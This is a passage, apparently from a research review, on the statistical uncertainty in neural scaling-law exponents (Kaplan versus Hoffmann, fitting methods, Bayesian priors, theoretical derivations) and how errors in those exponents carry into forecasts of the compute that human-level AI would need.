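Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation. When the standard fit's fitting loss is 180 percent above the minimum, settings with almost three times the lowest possible fitting loss count as "at least as good", and a better search would exclude many of them. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) searches over only α and β, which takes less computation, because ordinary linear regression can find the best E, A and B once those two are given. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that this works for squared errors in the loss itself but not for the usual penalty on errors in its logarithm. The method finds the minimum more reliably, but it does not narrow the range of exponents that fit almost equally well.

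Ideally, the envelope would include only fits within a small margin of the true minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei's method can compute such an envelope, but in the worst case the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For the five-parameter law, computing an envelope with a tight enough margin exceeded their compute budget. They instead drew the bands for the four real datasets using a local search from 20 starting points. This search can miss extreme fits, so the true envelopes at the thresholds they used are at least as wide as the bands drawn.

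To show ambiguity without the optimisation error, Mlodozeniec and Frei sampled ten synthetic data points between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP from a curve whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. They added 2 percent noise and fitted a three-parameter curve, a single power law with a floor. Two fits within 1 percent of the minimum implied compute requirements that differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the largest run. A better optimiser could not remove that gap. However, they designed the original curve so that several laws would fit it well, and they added a lot of noise. At a loss of 3 nats, 2 percent is 0.06 nats, more than seven times the spread of 0.008 between the small language models with different seeds. The factor of 74.6 is therefore evidence that the problem can occur, but not an estimate of its usual size.

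The synthetic data also show why an envelope is not a confidence interval. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, all fits within 1 percent of the minimum predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239, but the curve that generated the data gives 0.045, far below that range. That curve flattens on logarithmic axes because its exponent drops. The fitted formula can flatten only by having a floor, so every near-optimal fit includes a floor that the true curve does not have.

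A confidence interval also needs a threshold that depends on the number of runs. With least squares and normally distributed errors, a 95 percent interval for a prediction covers roughly the fits whose squared error is within 3 percent of the minimum for 123 runs and five parameters, or within about 80 percent for ten runs and three parameters. These figures are only a guide because the Huber penalty behaves differently, but they suggest that a 1 percent threshold was very strict for the ten synthetic points and a 180 percent threshold very loose for any of the real datasets. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore indicate how much the answer can depend on incidental choices, such as the starting grid and the solver's settings, when a researcher reports a single fit. They are not margins of error on a compute requirement.

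### Which new runs would separate the rival curves

Widening the range of compute is the most direct way to distinguish the curves. The gap grows with the square of t, so doubling the number of orders of magnitude covered makes the largest gap between two well-matched curves about four times bigger. Smaller runs take little compute, but they can be too small to be useful. Zhao and Ren describe a plateau at small amounts of data, where a model does no better than a best guess and the power law has not yet begun.

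Larger runs are more informative about E because their loss is closer to that floor. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls E the most challenging parameter to identify, because doing so requires runs in which every resource is large, and those are the most expensive.

Repeating runs with new random seeds reduces noise, but noise may not be the main obstacle. The smallest seed-to-seed spread that Ajroldi and colleagues measured was 0.0027 nats. With that much noise, four runs (one at each power of ten from 10¹⁹ to 10²²) would favour the true curve in the example by about four standard errors. With a spread of 0.008 nats, reaching two standard errors would take about nine runs, which is fewer than most scaling studies have.

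Using one learning rate for every model size can bend the loss curve, and repeating the runs with new seeds would not average this distortion out. A bend of 0.007 nats would look the same as a change of 0.02 in γ. Tuning the learning rate separately for each model size is therefore likely to improve the exponent estimates more than repeating badly tuned runs.

How well a set of runs separates α from β depends partly on the ratios of tokens to parameters. Kricheli and colleagues recommend choosing two ratios that are far apart, dividing the runs equally between them and spacing model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. Twenty runs split between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter pass their test, but the ratios used by Volkova and colleagues, from 30 to 200, fail it. In Kricheli and colleagues' own experiments, runs laid out as a grid gave better predictions than runs at similar ratios in 97.3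 percent of 1,500 comparisons. However, none of the models had more than 77 million parameters. When the team compared subsets of equal size from ten public collections of runs, the grid-like subsets did better only about half the time. The advice has a sound mathematical basis, but the evidence for it at larger scales is weak.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, choose training runs one at a time. Their method keeps several rival fits, compares their predictions for the large models of interest, and picks the run that should reduce the uncertainty in those predictions the most per unit of compute. They tested it on existing data, including 404 runs from Farseer, a study that varied model size and data, and held out seven runs that used more compute. A fit to chosen runs that used 10 percent of the total compute explained 93 percent of the variation in the held-out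 losses. A fit to all 404 runs explained 91 percent, compared with 79 percent for the half that used more compute and 51 percent for the half that used less.

The lower-compute half did worst because a close fit to small runs is weak evidence about large ones. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, a formula also extrapolated poorly even though it closely matched the runs it was fitted to, including those with the largest budgets. Choosing runs carefully helps if the formula is right. Li and colleagues caution that their method may be less reliable if the curve changes abruptly beyond the pilot runs in a way the formula does not allow for.

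### Whether Bayesian priors help

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that reflects what the researcher believed before seeing the runs. It then gives more weight to parameter values that fit the runs better. When several sets of values fit equally well, their relative weights depend only on the prior. In the example above, knowing E to within 0.02 nats from some other source would determine γ to within about 0.005.

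Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* calls E a "dangling parameter" because the only apparent way to estimate it is to estimate the other four parameters as well. Sempere had no strong view on whether scaling laws overfit past data, and expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether they will continue to hold.

An independent estimate of an exponent may be easier to get. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* measures how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer, and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. It derives the exponent for models limited by data from these two rates. A forecaster could use the result as a prior for β, but would still have to estimate α and E, and the prior would only be as good as the theory behind it.

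In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) put their prior on the shape of the whole curve. They generated synthetic scaling curves, some with breaks where the slope changes or the loss temporarily rises, and trained a transformer to predict a range of continuations, with probabilities, from the first part of each curve. On real scaling curves, the method estimated uncertainty better than standard Bayesian fits of existing formulas, with the largest gains when data were scarce.

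This prior would barely distinguish the two curves in the example, with exponents of 0.16 and 0.18, because for one of its families of curves it puts 95 percent of the probability on exponents between about 0.02 and 1. It also assumes that if the observed part of a curve ends in a decline, no further breaks follow. Lee and colleagues made this choice because allowing for unforeseen breaks would make the uncertainty excessive and the predictions poor. The intervals are therefore narrower partly because of this assumption, and a compute forecast that extends many orders of magnitude beyond the data depends heavily on it.

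## Why do separate studies report different exponents?

Studies report different exponents partly because researchers count parameters, tune training runs and fit curves differently, and partly because the exponents themselves depend on the data and the model. Standard errors don't reflect either source of variation. The best-known dispute, between Kaplan and Hoffmann over the allocation exponent, was almost entirely due to differences in method. Differences in the compute exponent, which matters more for a forecast, are less well understood.

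### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the allocation exponent

Kaplan and colleagues measured an allocation exponent of 0.88, which a correction for batch size reduced to 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 0.88 result and then corrected Kaplan's method one step at a time. The analysis covered over 900 training runs on two web datasets, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

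| Method (each row adds a change) | Exponent on RefinedWeb (95% interval) | Exponent on OpenWebText2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 0.864 (0.82 to 0.90) |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 0.699 (0.66 to 0.72) |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.603 (0.57 to 0.63) |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 0.574 (0.54 to 0.61) |
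| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54) |

The output layer turns a model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out of the parameter count and therefore out of the compute estimate. This understates compute by roughly 10 percent for the larger models in the set and 90 percent for the smallest. Small models therefore look smaller than they are, and the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

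Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. The best total training length for small models was often no longer than that, so they had to train on extra tokens to get through warmup. Above that scale, the best number of tokens grew slowly and most of the added compute went into model size, which again inflated the exponent. Porian and colleagues instead used a warmup of one token per parameter.

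Hoffmann's team had attributed the difference in exponents to learning-rate decay, which means gradually lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan's schedule spread the decay over 131 billion tokens, but the compute-optimal models in this range trained on at most 10 billion, so their learning rate hardly fell. Matching the decay to the length of each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and tuning the optimiser had a larger effect. Kaplan's batches of about half a million tokens gave the smallest models only a few hundred training steps. Choosing the batch size and learning rate for each model size brought the exponent to 0.5, even without decay.

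Between the first row and the last, the output layer accounts for 38 percent of the change on RefinedWeb, and warmup and optimiser tuning account for 31 percent each, although applying the corrections in a different order might change these shares. Tuning matters less for the published figure of 0.73, which already includes the batch-size correction. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but went back to the old parameter count and warmup, they got 0.717, so these two choices are enough to explain nearly all of the published gap.

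The intervals for RefinedWeb are never more than 0.03 wide, yet the exponent moved by 0.34.

### A check by calculation

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what Kaplan's team would have measured if the Hoffmann law were true. Kaplan's parameter count excluded the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer of fixed proportions, embeddings grow with the width of the model, while the other parameters grow with its cube. For the models in the Hoffmann study this gives

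N_total ≈ N + 47,491 N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. At about 10 million non-embedding parameters, embeddings make up half the model.

In terms of N, the best model size no longer follows a power law in compute. Pearce and Song's formula, with the exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a local allocation exponent of 0.76 for the smallest models. The exponent rises to nearly 1 at around two million parameters, then falls to 0.61 at 100 million and 0.53 at 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a single power law to the best ones. The fitted exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original values. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Barkeshli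 and colleagues also reproduced the discrepancy in experiments by changing whether they counted embeddings.

Pearce and Song attribute the whole gap to differences in counting, but in Porian and colleagues' step-by-step reproduction, counting explains little more than a third of it. This is probably partly because Pearce and Song's simulation includes models thousands of times smaller than any that Porian and colleagues trained, and embeddings make up most of the parameters in such small models. Porian and colleagues add that Pearce and Song arrived near 0.73, instead of the uncorrected 0.88, because they overlooked the long warmup. The two studies agree that learning-rate decay was not the main cause. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, choosing the best learning rate for each model changed the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49, whereas different decay schedules changed it by 0.03 at most.

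### What the dispute meant for the compute exponent

The two original studies also disagreed about how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan's exponent was 0.057, or 0.050 after the batch-size correction, while the Hoffmann law implies 0.155 with the original values and 0.178 with the refitted ones. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's parameter count, model sizes and formula (which has no loss floor) to the Hoffmann law, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. Most of the apparent threefold disagreement therefore comes from describing similar curves in different ways, though a gap of about 0.01 remains.

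A study's method can badly distort one exponent and barely affect the other. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, the corrections lowered the allocation exponent from 0.84 to 0.50 but left the curve of best loss against compute nearly unchanged. Long warmups and large batches had made small models perform worse than they should, while omitting the output layer from the compute count had understated the compute they used, and the effects of these errors on the curve happened to cancel. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, barely changed the allocation exponent, but it lowered the loss more at larger budgets and seemed to make the curve steeper.

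### Bias from the fitting method

Hoffmann's IsoFLOP method has its own bias, because the true loss curve at each budget is only roughly a parabola. If α and β differ, the curve rises more steeply on one side, and the minimum of the fitted parabola is displaced from the true minimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* derives the size of this shift and shows that it is the same factor at every budget. The shift therefore changes the height of the line through the minima but not its slope, so the allocation exponent is unaffected. With the published Hoffmann values and model sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, the height is off by 4.1 percent, even with noiseless data.

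The estimated slope is wrong when the range of model sizes drifts. Researchers choose sizes around a guess of where each minimum will be. If the guesses get worse as the budgets grow, the displacement changes from one budget to the next and tilts the line. The published curves from the Hoffmann study, Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek all show signs of such drift. The paper's simulations used noisy experiments with a drifting range and very unequal exponents (α = 0.465 and β = 0.155). In the worst of 9,216 fits, the parabola method missed the allocation exponent by 716 percent, compared with 44 percent for a careful fit of the full five-parameter law. These are extreme cases, since some of the simulated studies had only two budgets with four models each.

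On the real Llama 3 runs, the parabola method's estimate of the optimal number of training tokens at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 60 percent higher than the full fit's. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5 percent of the compute. That is expensive for a developer but negligible for a compute forecast, which has to use the full fit anyway.

The exponents from the full fit depend on the choice of penalty. The paper's appendix reports fits to 217 of the recovered Hoffmann runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP. Least squares gives α = 0.351 and β = 0.459, while a Huber penalty gives 0.324 and 0.408. The difference in β is more than twice the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues reported. Switching from least squares to the Huber penalty lowers the compute exponent from 0.199 to 0.181 but changes the allocation exponent by less than 0.01.

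### Formulas in which model size and data interact

The Hoffmann law implies that enlarging a model lowers its loss by the same amount however much data it trains on. *Skaling*, a paper from researchers at Meta, tests this assumption on 404 runs from the Farseer study, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The researchers estimated the slopes of the loss surface from neighbouring runs, without choosing a formula first. Across the whole grid of runs, the benefit of extra parameters varied with the amount of data, and it was usually larger when models had more data.

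The Skaling formula allows for this through its power k, and it reduces to the Hoffmann law when k is 1. The researchers report prediction errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller than with the Hoffmann law. On the Farseer runs, the average error fell from 1.48 to 0.47 percent for models larger than those in the fit, and from 1.98 to 0.88 percent for longer training runs. The results are less consistent for runs that exceed the fitted ones in both size and data, which are closest to what a forecaster needs to predict. On seven such runs from Farseer, the error fell only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.31 percent, while on three from Meta's own grid it fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent.

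The new formula changes the exponents far more than it changes the predictions. With the extra power, the compute exponent becomes kαβ/(α+β).

| Runs | Formula | k | Compute exponent | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Hoffmann | 1 | 0.127 | 0.45 |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.41 | 0.072 | 0.03 |
| Meta's grid | Hoffmann | 1 | 0.162 | 1.75 |
| Meta's grid | Skaling | 0.31 | 0.105 | 1.14 |

The compute exponent falls by 35 to 43 percent, and the floor also falls, as in the runs of Ajroldi and colleagues. The Meta team attributes the low floors to a trade-off between E and k, and doesn't believe the floor for Farseer is really near zero. A forecaster who adopts one of the new exponents therefore has to adopt its floor and k too.

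The strength of the interaction also varies. On the recovered Hoffmann runs, k is 0.77, and the new formula predicts about as well as the old one. The Meta team suggests that training settings may explain some of this, because poorly tuned runs can hide or distort an interaction. The effect on allocation is also inconsistent. As compute grows, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls on the Farseer data but rises on Meta's own grid.

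### Exponents that change with scale

All of these formulas assume that the exponents stay fixed. A smoothly broken power law lets them change. With one variable and one break it can take the form

L = E + b N^(−c₀) (1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The reducible loss falls with exponent c₀ well below the scale d and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to several variables at once, including model size, dataset size, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. The extended formula can also describe cases where increasing a variable makes a model worse, as with too high a learning rate or too many passes over a small dataset. The paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than with the Hoffmann formula and several alternatives, over a varied set of tasks.

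If the curve has breaks, no single exponent describes it. A forecast needs the exponent that holds between the largest run and the target, but runs that stop well short of a break contain almost no information about the slope beyond it. Each break also adds at least three parameters to estimate, and extra parameters can make predictions worse. In tests by the *Skaling* team, the nine-parameter formula from the Farseer study had an error of 4.13 percent on longer training runs, twice that of the five-parameter Hoffmann law, though the team could not rule out that a better fitting procedure would have helped.

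### Differences that come from the data and the model

Better methods would not make every study agree. The appendix of *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* collects allocation exponents from many fields, including these.

| Data | Model | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, DeepSeek's early dataset | Transformer | 0.45 |
| Web text, DeepSeek's later dataset | Transformer | 0.52 |
| Web text, OpenWebText2 | Transformer (DeepSeek) | 0.58 |
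| Web text | Transformer (OLMo) | 0.46 |
| Web text | Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to the transformer (OLMo) | 0.55 |
| DNA sequences | Transformer | 0.55 |
| DNA sequences | Mamba, another alternative | 0.39 |
| Protein sequences | Trained to predict the next unit | 0.58 |
| Protein sequences | Trained to fill in hidden units | 0.78 |
| Text, video and images | Language part | 0.47 |
| Text, video and images | Vision part | 0.37 |

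Some of this spread is error. The exponents for model size and data should add up to about one, since compute is proportional to model size times data. For the DNA models, they add up to 1.10 for the transformer and 0.88 for Mamba. The difference of 0.16 between the architectures is therefore not much bigger than these errors of 0.10 and 0.12. Most of the studies in the collection also used the parabola method.

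DeepSeek attributed its three results to data quality, arguing that developers with better data should use a larger share of any added compute to increase model size. Porian and colleagues also studied the third dataset and got an exponent of 0.52, while DeepSeek got 0.58. The cause is still unsettled, but they suspect that DeepSeek's runs were long enough to repeat some of the text, in which case the difference would be due to scarce data rather than good data.

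Barkeshli and colleagues provide more controlled evidence. They trained two-layer transformers on real web text, then on text generated by very small language models, and finally on sequences that preserved only how often one token follows another. The parameter exponent changed steadily as the data became simpler, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. Only the data changed, so this is good evidence that the parameter exponent depends on the data. However, the models were tiny, and none of the simplified datasets resembles what a developer would train on.

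Studies that fitted the Hoffmann formula to language data are the easiest to compare on the compute exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives 0.178, Meta's grid 0.162, the runs of Ajroldi and colleagues 0.133 and the Farseer runs 0.127. The highest is 40 percent above the lowest. These studies differ in text, tuning and range of model sizes all at once, so it isn't possible to say how much of the spread each factor causes. Volkova and colleagues' fits for five optimisers suggest that the training recipe could account for a good part of the spread.

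Forecasters of human-level AI have to choose an exponent for "most cognitive work", but no study has measured one. Web text covers much of human knowledge, but office work also involves images, software, long projects and feedback from other people. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions, has its own exponents. If AI must reach human level in every important domain, the domain that needs the most compute sets the requirement, and an exponent averaged over all domains would underestimate it. If skills transfer well between domains, separate exponents matter less. Forecasters usually use the exponent for web text because researchers have measured it most often.

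### Can theory fix the exponent?

A theory that derived exponents from measurable properties of text would avoid much of this trouble. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* does so for the data exponent, using two statistics. (The paper calls them γ and β, but here they are g and c, to keep them apart from the compute and data exponents.)

The first exponent, g, describes how much context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards a limit as n grows, and the excess over that limit shrinks as n^(−g). The second exponent, c, describes how quickly the influence of a token fades. The correlation between tokens n positions apart shrinks as n^(−c).

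A dataset of D tokens contains random noise, which makes estimated correlations uncertain by an amount proportional to D^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the correlation at that distance stands out from the noise, so n^(−c) has to exceed roughly D^(−1/2). The longest usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns everything within that distance, its remaining loss comes from the context it cannot yet use, and substituting the longest usable context into the first statistic gives

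reducible loss ∝ D^(−g/(2c))

The researchers measured both statistics in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | g | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data extends the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and removes about 35 percent of the reducible loss. To test the predictions, the researchers trained transformers on datasets of different sizes and fitted an exponent to the losses. The exponent's 95 percent interval overlapped the predicted range on both datasets, with fits using up to the first 10 of 12 points for TinyStories and all 8 points for WikiText. This agreement is impressive because the researchers did not adjust the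 prediction to match the observed slopes.

The theory is not yet precise enough to replace measurement. The error on the WikiText exponent is 18 percent of its value, about three times the relative error that Besiroglu and colleagues found for β by fitting runs. The first statistic also depends partly on training, because counting every possible context is infeasible and the researchers had to estimate it from the losses of trained models. Both predicted values are well below Hoffmann's 0.28, but they are not directly comparable with it because the datasets differ and the fits appear to treat the floor as zero, which lowers the exponent.

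The small scale of these experiments is a more serious limit. The longest usable context was a few tens of tokens, whereas leading developers train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The WikiText correlations already fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the researchers used only the rate for shorter distances. The theory implies that the data exponent should change once a dataset is large enough to reveal the longer-range correlations, which would put a break in the scaling law.

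Researchers would still have to estimate the parameter exponent, α, from training runs. If the errors in α and β were independent and as large as Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, knowing β exactly would remove a little under half of the variance in the compute exponent. Other theoretical work has derived an allocation exponent of 0.5 in simplified models, but many pairs of α and β give that value.

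The exponent also depends on the learner. According to the paper, shallow networks should do worse than its formula predicts, and convolutional networks can beat the rate that transformers follow in artificial languages. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on data simple enough to analyse fully, random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points. The ideal method for this data is to count how often each point follows another. Counting has a data exponent of 1, but the transformers' exponent was about 0.75. The loss still followed a power law, although neither the walks nor the graph contained one, so power laws in text cannot be the only source of power laws in loss.

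## How does an error in an exponent become an error in required compute?

An error in a scaling exponent causes a larger error in required compute the further the target is from the training runs. With the exponents and standard errors from the refit of the Hoffmann runs, cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute, with a standard error of about 0.2. That error is modest, but forecasts often extrapolate beyond a tenfold cut, and varying the exponents without adjusting the other parameters can nearly triple the error.

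### Deriving the compute exponent

Under the Hoffmann law, the reducible loss R is the sum of a parameter term and a data term:

R = A/N^α + B/D^β

With a fixed budget, C = 6ND, a developer can make the model larger only by training it on fewer tokens. A model that is 1 percent larger has a parameter term about α percent smaller, while 1 percent fewer tokens make the data term about β percent larger. At the best split the two changes cancel:

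αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Zhao and Ren show that only one split satisfies this condition, because reducible loss at a fixed budget falls and then rises as model size grows.

The condition also fixes each term's share of R. The parameter term makes up a fraction a = β/(α+β), which is the allocation exponent, and the data term makes up the rest. These shares are the same at every budget, so cutting R tenfold means cutting both terms tenfold. That takes 10^(1/α) times as many parameters and 10^(1/β) times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so R falls as C^(−γ), where

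1/γ = 1/α + 1/β

This is the same as γ = αβ/(α+β). The compute needed to reach a given R is

C = 6 × (A/(aR))^(1/α) × (B/((1−a)R))^(1/β)

where the first bracket, raised to its power, is the number of parameters and the second is the number of tokens.

All of this assumes that the two terms add up, which leads to poor predictions in the region forecasters care about most. *Skaling* used Farseer runs with less compute to predict the loss of the 112 runs with the most. For runs near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, the average error was 3.47 percent with the Hoffmann formula, 0.88 percent with Skaling's own formula, and 0.77 percent with a simple power law fitted separately at each ratio. A forecaster who assumes one fixed ratio could therefore fit loss against compute directly and avoid estimating α and β, although such a curve can't show which ratio is best.

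### What a tenfold cut costs

The table applies these formulas to three published fits of the Hoffmann runs. The last column uses an arbitrary target of 0.01 nats above each fit's floor. For comparison, under the refitted law, Chinchilla is about 0.16 nats above the floor.

| Fit | 1/α | 1/β | Orders of magnitude of compute per tenfold cut (1/γ) | Compute to reach R = 0.01 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
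| Hoffmann, unrounded | 2.95 | 3.51 | 6.46 | 3 × 10³² |
| Refit, 240 runs | 2.88 | 2.73 | 5.61 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Refit with the five outliers | 2.90 | 2.21 | 5.11 | 2 × 10²⁹ |

These compute requirements and the errors below are calculated from the studies' fitted values. The studies do not report them.

Almost all of the variation comes from the data exponent. The number of parameters needed for a tenfold cut is nearly the same in all three fits, but the number of tokens needed ranges from about 160 to over 3,000 times as many.

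### Propagating the standard errors

The delta method is a standard way to carry a small error through a formula. It replaces the curve with its tangent at the best estimate. The slope of 1/α is −1/α², so an error of 0.02 in α changes 1/α by about 0.02/α². If the errors in α and β are independent, their effects combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

σ(1/γ) = √[(σ_α/α²)² + (σ_β/β²)²]

In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, both exponents have a standard error of 0.02. For each tenfold cut in reducible loss, the error in α adds an uncertainty of 0.17 orders of magnitude to the required compute, and the error in β adds 0.15. Combined in quadrature, they give 0.22. Including the five outliers increases the error in β, which raises the total to 0.31.

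Epoch AI assumed wider errors in its interactive model, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around the original exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. The two parts are 0.43 and 0.64, and the total is 0.77 (or 0.75 with the unrounded exponents). The total error is 3.5 times as large, although the standard deviations are only 2.5 times as large, because the exponents are lower and are squared in the denominators. The same standard deviation on two exponents of 0.40 would give a total of only 0.44.

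The refit's figure of 0.22 assumes that the errors in α and β are independent. If the two exponents always erred in the same direction by the same amount, it would rise to 0.31. If they erred in opposite directions, the effects would nearly cancel. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report for the allocation exponent suggests how the errors are related. That exponent depends on the ratio of β to α, so errors in the same direction partly cancel in it. Its standard error of 0.018 is slightly smaller than independent errors would produce, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 and raises 0.22 to about 0.24. But the published standard error of 0.02 for α and β is rounded, and small changes in it would change the implied correlation a lot.

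The error per tenfold cut can also be expressed as a percentage of the distance from the pivot, measured in orders of magnitude of compute. An error of 0.22 in 5.61 is 4 percent, so a target ten orders of magnitude beyond the pivot has a standard error of about 0.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.5. With Epoch AI's wider errors, the percentage is 12 and the factor for the same target is about 15.

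### Why the distance has to start at the pivot

These calculations assume that the runs determine the reducible loss well at the pivot and that only the slope beyond it is uncertain. Zhao and Ren use synthetic runs to illustrate how the uncertainty band around a fitted line widens steadily with the logarithm of the distance from the runs, even when the floor and the form of the law are known exactly.

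*Practical Scaling Laws* centres its variables near the pivot to make its fits more stable. Before fitting, it divides model size and token count by their geometric means in the training set, which are 871 million parameters and 15.8 billion tokens for the recovered Hoffmann runs. Without this step, each coefficient is tightly coupled to its exponent. Centring does not change the exponents or the floor, but the new coefficients measure the size of each term in the middle of the data, where the runs determine it best.

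Writing these means as N₀ and D₀, and the optimal model size and token count at the target as N and D, the error in log₁₀ C has two parts:

- from the parameter exponent, (σ_α/α) × log₁₀(N/N₀)
- from the data exponent, (σ_β/β) × log₁₀(D/D₀)

Under the refit, reaching the target of 0.01 nats requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens, both a little over five orders of magnitude above the centre of the data. The two parts of the error are 0.31 and 0.28 orders of magnitude, which combine in quadrature to 0.42.

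The error is much larger if a forecaster changes the exponents but keeps A and B fixed. A is the size of the parameter term for a model with one parameter, and B is the size of the data term after one token. Fixing them therefore moves the pivot to one parameter and one token, a scale at which nobody has trained a model. The distances from the pivot grow from about five orders of magnitude to 14.3 and 15.4. With the same standard errors, the total error in compute rises from 0.42 to 1.18 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 15.

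Most of the extra spread comes from curves that contradict the training runs. For example, lowering β by 0.05 to 0.23 in the rounded Hoffmann values, with B fixed, quadruples the data term at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens from 0.16 to 0.66 nats. The altered law would predict the same loss for Chinchilla as the refitted law predicts for a model trained with about 3,000 times less compute. It would also fit the original runs badly, because the data term at 15.8 billion tokens would more than triple.

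### How the floor changes the error

A fit with a lower compute exponent, γ, also has a lower loss floor, E. At the centre of the Hoffmann data, the refitted reducible loss is about 0.76 nats, so a 4 percent error in γ should come with an error of 0.03 nats in E. This matches the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues found for E.

For a target set as a distance above the floor, the effects of the slope and the floor add up. Together they have the same effect as moving the target 0.43 of a tenfold cut further away, which raises the error from 0.42 to about 0.52 orders of magnitude. In the earlier example of two invented curves, the shallower one needed 13 times as much compute to come within 0.05 nats of its floor. The slope alone accounts for a factor of about 5.6, and the lower floor accounts for the rest. If the target is a fixed total loss, the floor's effect opposes the slope's.

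### Drawing the parameters together

Barnett and Besiroglu's original forecast used single values for the scaling law's parameters, though they said that uncertainty about both the values and the form of the law would be appropriate. Epoch AI's interactive version added uncertainty by drawing A, B, α and β from four normal distributions. Its description gives a mean and standard deviation for each parameter but no correlations. The standard deviations of A and B are both 25, so their typical variation is far too small to offset a change of 0.05 in an exponent.

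For the target of 0.01 nats, the delta method gives a standard error of about 3.7 orders of magnitude in required compute when Epoch AI's parameter values are drawn separately. The standard error falls to about 1.5 orders of magnitude if the exponents keep the same errors but the curve is held fixed at the middle of the Hoffmann data. More than half of the original spread therefore comes from drawing the parameters separately.

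Epoch AI wanted a wide distribution because it considered its values "illustrative and highly speculative guesses" and because the Hoffmann law came from internet text, whereas the forecast concerns scientific work. A law for scientific text could have different coefficients as well as different exponents, so a curve that misses the Hoffmann runs is not necessarily wrong. But drawing coefficients and exponents separately puts the pivot at one parameter and one token, and this arbitrary choice determines how much uncertainty is added. A forecaster who wants to allow for different data could instead set the uncertainty at the pivot directly, for example by letting each term vary there by a chosen percentage.

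Whole bootstrap refits are the simplest way to preserve the correlations. Each refit estimates E, A, B, α and β together from one resample of the runs. The forecaster solves for the required compute with each set of values, then takes the median and percentiles of the results. Because each set stays intact, every curve still passes close to the data. Draws from a Bayesian posterior, of the kind Lee and colleagues favour, serve the same purpose.

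Besiroglu and colleagues used the variances and covariances from their 4,000 refits to test whether the original Hoffmann values could be correct. When they tested each parameter separately, E was the most discrepant, with a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ that so large a gap would arise by chance. A joint test of the unrounded values gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸. The joint test is so much stronger because the parameters can vary widely only in certain combinations, so a set of values can lie well outside the plausible region even if each value looks only moderately unusual by itself.

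A table of covariances may still be too simple, because it represents the plausible region as a stretched ellipse. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped the near-optimal fits to a synthetic scaling curve and found a long, bent region. They used a loose tolerance to make the shape visible, and a tighter one would give a smaller region that looks straighter. Drawing from the refits themselves avoids the problem, whereas drawing from a normal distribution with the right covariances would include some parameter sets that fit badly.

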